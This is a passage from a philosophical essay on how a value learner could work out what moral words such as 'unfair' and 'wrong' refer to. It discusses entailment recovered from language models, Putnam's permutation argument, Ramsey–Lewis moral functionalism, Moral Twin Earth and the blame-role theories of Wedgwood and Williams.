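These theorems concern logical words, so they apply to "unfair" only by analogy. The case of logic suggests that a learner should record what people deny separately from what they don't accept. Someone who refuses the step "He broke the law, so it was cruel" may deny that the act was cruel, or may think that the premise doesn't settle it. A learner could ask, "Do you think it was not cruel, or is that still open?" In the painters' example, refusing an argument was informative only because we had already assumed the ordinary meaning of "not". A learner could also ask what people infer from a denial, such as whether someone who denies that a rota was unfair thinks that nobody is owed an apology.

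Limits on which hypotheses a learner considers also help fix meaning. Nobody has a set of principles for "unfair" that works as well as compositionality does for "or", but the requirement about swaps has a rough moral counterpart. Marta and Owen both accepted that what was wrong for the doctor to do would be wrong for anyone in exactly her position. A learner could rule out in advance any hypothesis on which an act becomes wrong merely because a different person did it. That would eliminate many odd hypotheses, though it wouldn't help decide whether the employee with the fast AI agent acted unfairly.

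Logic is also an unusually favourable case for the idea that rules of inference fix meaning. Bonnay and Westerståhl remark that nobody expects facts about the world to help determine the truth table for "or", whereas what "red" applies to depends on how the world is. If "unfair" is like "red" in this respect, the repairs to Carnap's problem won't be enough for a learner to work out what it refers to.

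### Recovering inferences from text

A language model is trained on the sentences people write one after another, not on a list of arguments they accept, so it has to recover the inferences from that text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a model that has learned the exact probability of every text could in principle do this, given strong assumptions about the people who wrote the texts. They study *entailment*, where x entails y if y is true in every situation where x is.

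In the simplest case, speakers choose each sentence at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Anyone who says "John has at least two cats" also believes that he has at least one, so both continuations are equally likely. But someone who says "John has at least one cat" is less likely to say "John has at least two cats" next than to repeat the sentence, because some people who say it think he has exactly one.

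Real people try to be informative, so a second theorem assumes speakers who weigh what a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. They also assume that the listener has fully absorbed everything said so far. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation inspired this model. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

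where "end" means that the speaker stops. The right-hand side compares saying y again with stopping, when y can tell the listener nothing new. If the comparison comes out the same after x, then y tells the listener nothing new there either, so x already entails it.

Running the test by counting sentences in real text would take far too much data. The researchers estimate that it needs about $10^{10}$ sentences to handle four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ to handle ten-word ones. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that the models of 2022 did this accurately enough. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) then tried a similar test on real models. The test detected entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. A plausible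 explanation is that people often write what already follows from what they've said, especially when they explain something or draw a conclusion. So the models had picked up something about entailment, but the theorem's assumptions about speakers were wrong in a way that matters. A value learner would face a further problem, because "He took twice as much" doesn't entail "That was unfair."

Even with unlimited data, a learner can fail if expressions change their meaning between contexts. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as programmers write checks that two pieces of code give the same result. If expressions never change their value between contexts, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order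 and represent each expression by the first string equal to it, so that expressions with the same value get the same representation.

This can become impossible when values do change with context. The researchers construct programs that check whether a number is smaller than a hidden constant, which may be infinite. If it is infinite, then however many numbers the learner tries, a large enough finite constant would have given the same answers. The researchers make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. The meaning of "fair" does seem to change with context, since a fair share of a cake is usually an equal one and a fair share of a tax bill often isn't.

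### Reinterpreting a whole language

Even a learner that recovered every entailment would know only how sentences relate to one another. In "Models and Reality" (1980) and other works, Hilary Putnam argued that this leaves open what any of the words refer to. Suppose that of three colleagues, Ida, Jon and Kim, only Ida cheated. Now let "Ida" refer to Jon, "Jon" to Kim and "Kim" to Ida, and let "cheated" stand for a property that only Jon has. "Ida cheated" is still true and "Jon cheated" is still false, because the names and the predicate have shifted together. If we reinterpret every name and predicate in a language this way at once, every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid argument stays valid. Putnam's own example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" as a sentence about cherries and trees.

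Collecting verdicts wouldn't help if the learner has them only in words, because the label "Ida's conduct was unfair" would survive the shift too. (Exchanging "right" and "wrong" throughout moral vocabulary would be a more modest version of the same trick.)

One natural answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that "causation fixes reference" is just another sentence we can reinterpret along with the rest. His critics responded that causation itself is supposed to fix reference, however we interpret the sentence about it. Murzi and Topey agree with the critics but add that we still need to explain what fixes reference where causes are unavailable, as in mathematics. A learner with a camera can use the causal answer for "cat". Whether it can do so for "unfair" depends on whether unfairness causes anything, which philosophers dispute.

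David Lewis gave a different answer in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). He held that some properties are more *eligible* than others to be what a word refers to, because the things that have them genuinely resemble one another. Being gold, for example, is more eligible than being either gold or a Tuesday. On his view, a word refers to whatever best combines eligibility with fit to what people say. This rules out the shifted interpretation, which fits perfectly but assigns most words to collections of things with nothing in common. Putnam could reply that "eligible" is just another word to reinterpret. Lewis would answer, as the critics did about causation, that reference depends on how alike things are, not on what anyone's theory says about their likeness.

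Lewis's proposal also favours plus over Kripke's quus. If Lewis is right, the eligibility of plus is part of what makes it the correct answer, whereas a learner's prior only makes it a better guess.

It is less clear how much this helps with value concepts. For Lewis, the most eligible properties are the fundamental ones that physics aims to discover, and other properties are less eligible the longer it takes to define them in those terms. Any such definition of unfairness would be extremely long. Eligibility could rule out the interpretation that "unfair" stands for a random collection of acts. But breaking the rules and having an advantage closed to others both seem natural enough to be what people mean by "unfair", and Lewis gives no easy way to tell which is more eligible. Instead of eligibility, the philosopher J. R. G. Williams relies on which interpretation would make people most reasonable.

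## Defining moral terms by their place in a network of beliefs

Putnam's puzzle raises doubt about what all the words of a language refer to at once. A value learner may face an easier problem, because it could already understand words like "pain", "promise" and "wages" and lack only the moral ones. David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap, developed a method for defining a whole group of unfamiliar words together, using only familiar ones.

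Suppose a newcomer to a film set has never heard the words "gaffer" or "best boy". She overhears that the gaffer is in charge of the lights and that the best boy is the gaffer's deputy. She can restate this without the new words by saying that somebody, $x$, is in charge of the lights, and somebody else, $y$, is $x$'s deputy. If only one pair of people on the set fits this description, the first is the gaffer and the second is the best boy.

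### The Ramsey–Lewis method

The general method has four steps:

1. Collect the accepted claims that contain the new terms $M_1, \dots, M_n$, and join them into one long sentence, $T(M_1, \dots, M_n)$.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives $T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$.
3. Claim that something fits: $\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\, T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Philosophers call this the *Ramsey sentence*.
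4. If only one sequence of things fits, let each term refer to whatever takes its place in that sequence.

Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, illustrates this kind of definition with thermodynamics. The theory describes what entropy does, what temperature does and how the two are related. Entropy is then the first member of the only pair of quantities that fits this description, or comes close enough.

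### Moral functionalism

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit apply the method to moral words and call the result *moral functionalism*. Instead of a scientific theory they use *folk morality*, which consists of ordinary people's moral beliefs and ways of reasoning. According to Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, it has three kinds of clause:

- *Input clauses* lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones. For example, killing is typically wrong.
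- *Internal role clauses* connect moral terms with one another. For example, what is best is always permissible.
- *Output clauses* connect moral judgments with behaviour. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

If $T$ joins all these clauses together and $x_i$ takes the place of "right", then

$$y \text{ is right} \iff \exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\,\big[\,y \text{ has } x_i \ \wedge\ T(x_1, \dots, x_n)\,\big].$$

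In words, to be right is to have the property that fills the "right" place in folk morality. No moral word appears after the "if and only if" sign. "Unfair" has the same form of definition. Its clauses might be that taking twice the pay for the same work is typically unfair, that unfair acts are usually wrong, and that people who think a division is unfair tend to complain.

These clauses are close to the data a value learner would collect. Michael Smith wrote in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people who acquire a concept acquire a set of "inferential and judgemental dispositions", and he took the platitudes about a concept to be statements of these dispositions. Eriksson and Francén point out in *Platitudes and Opacity* (2024) that people can have the dispositions without being able to state them. People can also state platitudes they don't follow, like the friend Robinson imagines in *Moral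 Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, who insists that nobody is running if their heels touch the ground but then points out several runners whose heels do. A learner should therefore rely more on how people reason with "unfair" than on how they define it.

Jackson and Pettit's main argument comes from debates about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it sometimes permits punishing the innocent, that it wrongly forbids doing less than the best, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause, respectively. Jackson and Pettit argue that utilitarians would win the debate if they could answer all such objections, because they would have shown that their theory makes true the clauses that give "right" its meaning.

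The argument is not decisive, because the clauses could be our best evidence about rightness without giving the word its meaning. A detective who explains every clue has also made the case, but the clues aren't what makes the butler guilty. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could fix the meaning. An intention to use the word as others do won't explain how English and Croatian speakers can disagree about what is morally good, since most of them have no intentions about each other's words. A learner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the clauses are useful to it whether they give the word its meaning or only provide evidence about rightness.

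Current folk morality contains contradictions, and no properties can fit a contradictory theory. Jackson and Pettit therefore use *mature folk morality*, which is what folk morality would become after enough debate and critical reflection. They also allow small adjustments, just as people went on believing in atoms but gave up the claim that atoms can't be split when physicists split the atom.

This lets a whole community be wrong about fairness. People who saw nothing unfair in barring women from the professions were wrong if their own morality, fully thought through, would have condemned it. But it also means that the inferences a learner can observe today reflect only an unfinished version of the theory that determines reference, so the learner would have to predict how people would revise it.

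### The permutation problem

The method works only if exactly one sequence of things fits the network. If the newcomer had heard only that the gaffer and the best boy are different people who work closely together, she couldn't have told which was which. Smith argued in 1994 that networks of colour words and moral words may also fail to determine which word refers to which thing, and called this the *permutation problem*.

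Lewis describes the problem for colours. Red is the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. Each half of this definition relies on the other, so we replace "red" and "experience of red" with variables. We are left with some surface property that typically causes some inner state, which fits green and the experience of green just as well. Adding more colour words makes the problem worse. If there are eleven colours and eleven words, and we specify only that each colour causes its own kind of experience, there are $11! = 39{,}916{,}800$ ways to match the words to the colours.

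For a moral example, take a network that consists of two claims:

- Nothing is both good and bad.
- The more good something is, the less bad it is.

Both claims stay true if the two words trade places:

| Act | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a child out of a river | good | bad |
| Whistling a tune | neither | neither |
| Pushing a child into a river | bad | good |

The claims are also true of hot and cold, and of rich and poor, so a learner can't even infer from them that the words have to do with value.

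Jackson and Pettit's kind of definition fails if there is a second solution. Their formula would then count both the rescue and the pushing as good, because each has a property that fills the "good" place in one of the solutions. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's definitions assume a unique solution. A folk morality weak enough to guarantee that something fits it may also allow several things to fit.

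A third claim, that we pursue what we judge good, breaks the symmetry. On the swapped reading, it means that we pursue what we judge bad, which is false, since people who think it bad to push children into rivers mostly don't do it. The claim rules out the swap because the learner already understands "pursue". If "pursue" and "avoid" could also trade places, the symmetry would return, so the learner must be able to recognise pursuit when it sees it.

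### Ways to break the symmetry

A defender of the method can reply that real networks are much richer than this one. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston says that one of our core beliefs about canary yellow is that it has "its own unique place" in the relations of similarity and difference among shades. If those relations are uneven enough, only one matching of words to colours will fit them.

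A larger network isn't always less symmetrical, however. Consider these claims:

- Everything obligatory is permissible.
- Every act is either permissible or wrong, and none is both.
- Some permissible acts are not obligatory.

If "obligatory" stood for being wrong, "wrong" for being obligatory, and "permissible" for being something one may leave undone, the first claim would mean that one may leave any wrong act undone, which is true. The other two claims would also be true. As with Carnap's deviant valuations, adding more claims of the same sort may not rule out this reinterpretation.

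A claim that treats "obligatory" and "wrong" differently helps to tell them apart. When somebody has to choose one of several options, at most one is obligatory, but several may be wrong. If Ida has promised to spend the evening with her sister, every other way of spending it is wrong. Swapping the two words would make the claim false, because it would then allow at most one wrong option. But even with this claim added, the network fits legal duties and prohibitions as well as moral ones. A learner that had only the relations among value words might work out which word was which and still not know whether they were about morality or the law.

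A learner that knows only how value words relate to each other could swap "good" and "bad", but a single agreed case, such as "Pushing a child into a river is bad", rules this out. Moral functionalism includes claims like this among its input clauses. Lewis also adds examples to his theory of colour, such as that red is the colour of pillar boxes. Relations among colours are then very useful, because someone who knows red and yellow can learn that orange lies between them. But Lewis warns that such relations are "useless by themselves". A value learner likewise needs some verdicts, or some inferences from ordinary facts to moral conclusions, before relations among value words can extend what it knows.

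People needn't all learn a word from the same examples. Pillar boxes are green in Ballybunnion, Ireland, and mailboxes are blue in New Haven. Nearly everyone knows that blood is red and leaves are green, but Lewis imagines a future in which leaves are extinct and people live in armour that hides their blood. He thinks they could still share colour words, since graffiti would cover everything. Similarly, one child may learn "unfair" from how a cake is divided and another from seeing somebody jump a queue. The examples needn't all be correct either. Johnston's core beliefs include only that *some* of the things we take to be clear cases of canary yellow really are canary yellow. A learner could make the same assumption about moral verdicts, trusting most of the clear ones but treating none as beyond correction.

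Links between moral terms and action are harder to use than the example of pursuit suggests. Robinson observes that Jackson's output clauses mostly concern moral *judgments*, not moral properties. Someone who judges a dog dangerous will keep away from it whether or not it is dangerous, so their caution doesn't reveal what danger is. Lewis's method also requires a claim to stay true when one name for a property replaces another. Suppose that being good is the same property as maximising happiness. "People pursue what they judge good" could be true while "People pursue what they judge to maximise happiness" is false, because many people have never thought of goodness that way. A learner may therefore be able to work out from the link to pursuit which word expresses approval, but not which property the word stands for.

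Defining "right" by its link to desire can also pick out the wrong act. In 1994 Smith held that the right act is the one we would want to perform if we were fully rational, which includes knowing all the relevant facts. Jackson's *A Correction to the Key Thought* (2024) tests this with the case of a doctor who has three drugs. One of drugs A and C will cure her patient and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which. Drug B will very probably cure him partially. A is in fact the cure, so if she knew all the facts she would want to give A. Jackson thinks she ought to give B, because giving A would risk the patient's life. Some philosophers disagree and say that A is the right choice even though she can't know it. Jackson holds that what one ought to do depends partly on desire, "but on much else besides".

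### Would everyone reach the same network?

Even a network with every kind of clause may develop in more than one way. Suppose that Marta and Owen, who disagree about the doctor's lethal injection, both started out with three beliefs:

- It is always wrong to kill an innocent person.
- It is never wrong to give a dying person the only relief from pain that there is, if they ask for it.
- Sometimes the only relief is a lethal injection.

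The three beliefs can't all be true. Marta gives up the first and Owen gives up the second. Both now have consistent beliefs, and neither has made a factual mistake. But a different property fills the place of "wrong" in each network, and the injection has only one of those properties.

Jackson hopes that reflection would eventually lead people like Marta and Owen to agree. In 1998 he conceded that if it didn't, "right" would have to mean right for this or that moral community. Jackson and Pettit defend the hope by pointing out that people who write books on ethics must think they have some chance of persuading their readers. This is weak evidence of convergence, since a writer can expect to persuade some readers without expecting to persuade all of them. If convergence fails, Jackson and Pettit say, the different mature moralities may still be similar enough for many moral disagreements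 to be genuine. In other cases people would merely be using words differently. They add that any theory of moral language has to allow for this, because whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question.

Robinson raises the harder question of which mature morality determines what Marta means *now* if there are several. She may already belong to a community that would settle on a particular one. If so, some present arguments are genuine disagreements and others are misunderstandings, but nobody can tell which because nobody knows what the future communities are. Or she may belong to no particular community. Then either her present judgments, rather than mature folk morality, determine what she means, or her words are vague on many of the questions she is arguing about. More reflection might not help, because people also disagree about what counts as reflecting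 well.

"Water" doesn't have this problem. Someone who thinks nothing burns under water is talking about the same liquid as a chemist who knows magnesium does, because both are trying to talk about a single natural substance. Robinson says the substance *anchors* the word, and doubts that anything anchors moral words as firmly.

Lewis thinks that if a theory has two very different solutions, its terms refer to nothing. If the solutions are similar, it is indeterminate which one the terms refer to, but whatever is true on both is simply true. A value learner could take the second approach by keeping every network that people might plausibly reach and treating as settled only what all of them imply. It would conclude that tormenting a cat for fun is wrong and leave the case of the doctor's injection open. But a company that has to rule on a complaint about shifts can't always leave the question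 open.

Smith has also become less confident that people share a single network. In 1994 he relied on the idea that people whose desires were immune to rational criticism would all come to want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024), he calls that approach a dead end and allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, a being that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it. He argues that every agent has reasons to help others and not to interfere with them, but expects that people would still need social rules to make these reasons precise. If he is right, a learner couldn't find the basis of morality just by recording which inferences people accept, though it would still have to study local rules to judge a shift rota.

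Robinson's own view, *ethical quasi-relativism*, is that people can have different moral concepts and still disagree in a way that matters. If two people argue about whether players may punch the ball in football, and one means soccer while the other means Australian rules, the argument ends when they notice. Marta and Owen could go on arguing even after noticing that they apply "wrong" by different standards. They attach the same consequences to the word, such as refusing to do the act and feeling guilty about having done it, but they disagree about which acts should have those consequences. Robinson thinks there may be no neutral standpoint from which to say who is right. Shared consequences can help a learner recognise another community's word for "wrong", but they don't establish that the two communities' words refer to the same property.

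## Fixing moral reference by role in choice and blame

Some philosophers think that if two communities use their words for "wrong" in the same way when deciding what to do and whom to blame, the words refer to the same property, even if the communities apply them to very different acts. If they are right, a value learner would find out more about what "wrong" refers to from how people use the word in choosing and blaming than from which acts they call wrong.

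### Moral Twin Earth

In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992) and related papers, Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its people use the word "right" much as we do. They usually do what they judge to be right, and they praise and blame one another accordingly. But their judgments have different causes. Suppose that on Earth, judgments about what is right depend on how much pleasure an act produces overall, while on Moral Twin Earth they depend on whether the act follows certain socially accepted rules. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise whenever doing so makes people happier on the whole, and her host says it is not.

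Horgan and Timmons argued against causal theories of moral reference, especially Richard Boyd's. Boyd holds that moral words refer in the way "water" does. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O, because H₂O regulated their use of the word. Similarly, he thinks "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of "good", even if nobody has identified that property yet.

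According to *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997), Boyd's theory is attractive because it explains how people with very different moral beliefs can be talking about the same thing, and how someone can still be talking about it after their moral views change. It also explains why nobody has found a definition of "good" by thinking about what the word means, just as nobody could have discovered that water is H₂O by thinking about what "water" means. On Boyd's theory, a value learner should look for the property that people's verdicts respond to, and the inferences they accept are only one kind of evidence about what it is.

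On this theory, the visitor and her host are talking about different properties, so they could both be right. They would disagree no more than someone who says that banks lend money and someone who says that banks are covered in grass. Yet most philosophers who consider the case feel that the two really do disagree about what is right. They conclude from Putnam's story that "water" means something else on the other planet, but they don't conclude the same about "right" from this one. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think that this objection makes any naturalist theory it applies to hopeless.

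Suppose a learner observes a company with two offices. People at both offices complain about unfairness and expect managers to correct it, but their judgments of unfairness depend on who did the most work at one office and on who most needs the money at the other. On a causal theory, the learner should conclude that the offices have two different concepts, and judge each office's complaints by that office's concept. But if the offices share a concept, at least one of them is often wrong about what is unfair.

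Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants for the sake of argument that people have the intuition about disagreement, but denies that it is evidence about meaning. Linguists rely on what competent speakers find acceptable in their own language, whereas this thought experiment relies on English speakers' judgments about an imaginary language that none of them speaks. Those judgments would be good evidence if everyone who understands a word implicitly knew what determines its application in every possible environment. Dowell thinks this requirement is much too demanding to fit how people learn words. Her argument is also a problem for Boyd's supporters, because it threatens the intuitions about Putnam's Twin Earth that helped make causal theories of "water" popular.

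David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. Two people who argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich may know all the facts about hot dogs and be arguing about how to use the word "sandwich". The visitor and her host may likewise be arguing about which property should be the referent of the word that guides everyone's conduct. If so, their disagreement is no evidence that they already refer to the same property.

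Sayre-McCord accepts the intuition but keeps part of the causal theory. He thinks moral words refer to *moral kinds*, the categories into which moral theory sorts things, just as chemistry sorts liquids. Acts could belong to the same moral kind even if they share nothing of scientific interest. The people of both planets may therefore be responding to the same moral kind through different natural properties. To find out whether they are, a learner would need a moral theory as well as data on what causes people's judgments.

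### Wedgwood's rule for decisions

Ralph Wedgwood's theory in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) depends on what moral judgments lead to instead of what causes them. His main example is the concept of one act being, all things considered, a better thing to do than another. As Sinclair explains, Wedgwood gives this concept a single basic rule: judging that $x$ is a better thing for you to do than $y$ commits you to intending to do $x$ rather than $y$, if you do either. This commitment means that if the judgment is rational, so is the intention. For example, if Ida judges that it would be better to spend the evening with her sister than to go to a concert, she is committed to choosing her sister over the concert, though she may do neither.

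To get from this rule to something in the world, Wedgwood extends Peacocke's idea that a concept refers to whatever makes its inferences correct. Peacocke was concerned with steps that lead to beliefs, which are correct when they are true. Wedgwood holds that intentions can be correct or mistaken too. So "better" refers to the relation that makes the step from judgment to intention meet two conditions:

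- **Validity.** If the judgment is true, the intention is correct and the opposite intention is a mistake.
- **Completeness.** The intention is correct only if the judgment is true.

Validity alone would allow "better" to stand for something too narrow, such as being the only option that saves a life. Completeness excludes this, because it can be correct to choose one option over another when nobody's life is at stake. Together the two conditions give

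$$x \text{ is better than } y \text{ for } z \text{ at } t \iff \begin{cases}\text{it is correct for } z \text{ to prefer } x \text{ to } y \text{ at } t, \text{ and}\\ \text{it is a mistake for } z \text{ to prefer } y \text{ to } x \text{ at } t.\end{cases}$$

People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth follow the same rule, so their words for "better" refer to the same relation, whatever causes them to use the words. Wedgwood suggests that "wrong" has a similar link to choice, because judging that an act is wrong leads to judging that it would be better not to do it.

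Wedgwood's theory connects the word "better" to choice, so it is more informative than saying that "better" applies to whatever is better. A learner could use it to recognise a foreign word for "better" by watching what people choose after using the word. But to find out which options the word really applies to, the learner would have to know which preferences are correct, and a learner that doesn't know what it is better to do probably doesn't know that either.

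### Williams's argument from blame

The philosopher J. R. G. Williams starts with a case like Moral Twin Earth. The citizens of Utilitas blame people for passing up an option that would have produced more pleasure, while the citizens of Kantopia blame people for acting in ways they could not will as a general law. A Kantopian thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a citizen of Utilitas thinks it isn't. If this is a real disagreement, their concepts of wrongness must refer to the same property.

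In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams tries to explain how they could. A concept $W$ plays what he calls the *blame role* if judging that someone's act is $W$ makes a person blame them for it, unless they have an excuse, and judging that the act is not $W$ prevents that blame. His *stability thesis* is that, necessarily, every concept with this role refers to moral wrongness. For illustration, he assumes that the Kantopians are right and that an act is wrong if it violates Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will as a general law.

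The argument depends on a theory of what determines which beliefs and desires people have. *Radical interpretation* is the view that the correct assignment of beliefs and desires to someone is the one that best accounts for what she is disposed to do, given her experiences. If the assignment only has to make her formally rational, far too many assignments qualify. A formally rational person has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, updates them on her evidence, and chooses what she most wants among the options she thinks she has. She could do all this while wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, or not caring what happens to her on future Tuesdays. The problem is much like the one Armstrong and Mindermann proved for learners that see only behaviour.

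Williams adds that the correct assignment makes a person respond as well as possible to good reasons. Suppose someone has seen 500 green emeralds and concludes that all emeralds are G. Her concept G could stand for green or for *grue*, which applies to things that are green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and first observed after it. All 500 emeralds were both green and grue. If seeing them gives her a reason to believe that all emeralds are green but no reason to believe that all are grue, then G stands for green. This argument relies on a claim about good reasons that some philosophers of probability would reject.

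He then applies the same method to Sally, who has a concept $W$ that plays the blame role. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was $W$ and blames him for it. She judges that his tactical voting was not $W$ and doesn't blame him for that. The argument goes as follows:

1. Sally's concept $W$ plays the blame role.
2. The correct interpretation of Sally is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons.
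3. That interpretation makes the links between her $W$-judgments and blame as reasonable as possible.
4. Those links are most reasonable if $W$ stands for moral wrongness.
5. So $W$ stands for moral wrongness.

Premise 4 sums up four moral claims about which judgments should directly produce or prevent blame. One can see how they work by trying out different things that $W$ might stand for:

| If $W$ stands for | "The cheating was $W$", so she blames him | "The voting was not $W$", so she doesn't |
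|---|---|---|
| being morally wrong | reasonable | reasonable |
| deceiving people for selfish ends | reasonable | unreasonable, as it might be wrong in some other way |
| being wrong or embarrassing | unreasonable, as it might only be embarrassing | reasonable |
| producing less pleasure than possible | unreasonable, as this doesn't make an act wrong | unreasonable, as a wrong act can produce the most pleasure |

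The last row assumes that Kant was right, in which case $W$ stands for violating the categorical imperative even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She then believes that Harry's cheating reduced pleasure, infers from her moral theory that it was wrong, and blames him because it was wrong. The table tests only the step from her judgment of wrongness to blame, and that step is reasonable even though her theory is false. The citizens of Utilitas are likewise talking about wrongness but are mistaken about what it is.

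Williams also criticises a rival explanation from Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, who use Lewis's idea that some properties are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. They suggest that ethics is a serious science, so its basic properties are as eligible as those of any other science. Williams asks us to imagine a community of egoists who think acts are wrong when they fail to serve the agent's own interests. Economics or psychology might treat self-interest as a basic property. It would then be as eligible as wrongness and fit the egoists' beliefs better, so their word would refer to it, and they wouldn't disagree with anyone else about what is wrong.

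### Why the learner also needs a moral theory

If the utilitarians were right instead of Kant, the same argument would show that both communities use "wrong" to refer to failing to maximise pleasure. The Kantopians would then be mistaken, although nothing about how either community thinks or blames would have changed. Williams acknowledges that his argument needs moral premises that people can reasonably dispute. The role of "wrong" in choice and blame therefore determines what the word refers to only when combined with the true moral theory, which a value learner doesn't have.

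On Williams's view, the learner should look for whatever property makes it appropriate to blame someone who has no excuse. Its uncertainty about what "wrong" refers to is then the same as its uncertainty about ethics. If it gives a 30% probability to Kant's theory, it should give 30% to the hypothesis that "wrong" refers to violating the categorical imperative, whether it is studying Kantopia or Utilitas. Recording more cases of blame would change that figure only if people's opinions about whom to blame are evidence about who deserves it. They may well be, but the learner would have to assume this as well.

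The argument has exceptions, and one shows why inferences would be useful. Suzy, like Sally, blames everyone she thinks has failed to maximise pleasure. But Sally arrived at utilitarianism by thinking about cases and arguing with people she trusts, whereas Suzy infers "It was $W$" directly from "It did not maximise pleasure", and nothing could stop her from making that inference. If Suzy's $W$ stands for wrongness, she has no good reason for the way she applies it, and if it stands for failing to maximise pleasure, she has no good reason to blame people for being $W$. Williams concludes that her concept's reference may be indeterminate, and he limits the stability thesis to people whose concept satisfies premise 3.

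Sally and Suzy could give identical verdicts, so a learner couldn't distinguish them by labels alone. It could ask each about an argument against utilitarianism, such as "The judge would have to frame an innocent man to keep the crowd happy, so not everything that maximises pleasure is right." Sally might at least hesitate, since she treats her theory as a conclusion she could have got wrong. Suzy would reject the argument whatever anyone told her about the innocent man.

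Williams also considers Sarpek, a Klingon (a warrior from *Star Trek*) who blames a woman named Theresa for being kind because his people's code of honour condemns mercy. If his upbringing justified his moral beliefs, he is talking about wrongness and has been misled. If nobody could be justified in believing that kindness is wrong, he may be more like Suzy, and his word may not clearly refer to wrongness. Williams doesn't choose between these descriptions. To decide whether a community with repugnant views shares our concept of wrongness, a learner would therefore need a view on when moral mistakes are reasonable.

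The argument also assumes that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever they want. Boyd and Peter Railton think these reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. If they are right, Williams can show only that people who share the relevant aims refer to the same property. This could still include people in both Utilitas and Kantopia, since utilitarians and Kantians may share those aims.

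### Is the role too thin?

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". He requires only a certain connection between people's judgments and intentions, yet concludes that their word stands for one particular property. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, extend the objection to any theory on which practical role alone determines reference.

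They imagine four people from isolated communities who share a word, "N". Each intends to do what they judge to be N, and feels remorse for not doing it. Anne calls only acts of selfless charity N, Beth only acts of wanton cruelty, Chris only acts that satisfy his current whims, and Doug only eating pizza. Their neighbours roughly agree with them. If practical role determines reference, "N" refers to the same property in all four communities. Suppose this property is maximising happiness.

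Schroeter and Schroeter think that a good interpretation should help explain how people reason and act, and should set a standard for their beliefs that isn't arbitrary. "N refers to maximising happiness" may help explain what Anne does, but it doesn't help predict what Doug will call N. It also makes nearly all of Doug's judgments false by a standard that has no basis in how he uses the word. People can be badly wrong about what they are referring to, as the chemist John Dalton was when he thought that atoms were indivisible. But Dalton's experiments and the results he wanted to explain justify taking his word "atom" to refer to atoms, and nothing similar connects Doug's word to happiness.

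Williams could reply that the standard isn't arbitrary, because it is the one that would make Doug's intentions and remorse reasonable. But then the standard comes from moral facts that Doug may have no way of discovering, so the two sides disagree about whether an interpreter may use such facts. Williams could also count Doug among the exceptions to his thesis. That would weaken the objection, but it would also mean that two communities need more than a shared practical role to be talking about the same subject.

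Schroeter and Schroeter further argue that the blame role doesn't even show that a word refers to something. A community could introduce a word "B" with the rule that one should blame people for acts one judges to be B, and not for acts one judges not to be B. That rule might only give people a way to express blame, much as "ouch" expresses pain. When a child says "Spinach is yuck!" and his father answers "No, spinach is not yuck!", neither has to be describing a property of spinach. And if "B" does refer to something, it might just refer to the property of being something the speaker blames people for. Williams can answer that this property fails the test in his table, since already blaming someone is no reason to blame them. But the rule doesn't mention reasons, so Schroeter and Schroeter think he has read too much into it.

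They also ask why a word's practical role should count for more than the way people apply it. They describe a glutton whose life revolves around pizza, so he always goes after anything he judges to be pizza. His word "pizza" still refers to pizza, and if he lost interest in the food, he would go on calling it "pizza". Somebody on Moral Twin Earth who came to care about different things might instead change which acts she called "right". A learner could test for this difference by asking people which inferences they would keep if their priorities changed. If they would still go from "It is right" to doing the act, but would change which acts they call right, the word's practical role probably matters more to the concept than how they apply it.

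On their view, people's use of a word to keep track of a subject suggests that the word refers to something. People ordinarily use "right" this way. They collect beliefs about what is right, apply them to new cases, accept testimony, and revise the beliefs when they conflict. But different communities may keep track of different things with the word, so the people of Utilitas and Kantopia might not be talking about the same thing after all. The learner's target is then whatever a community keeps track of through its whole practice of applying and revising the word. This makes the steps from ordinary facts to moral conclusions at least as important as the steps from moral conclusions to action.

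### Attitudes instead of properties

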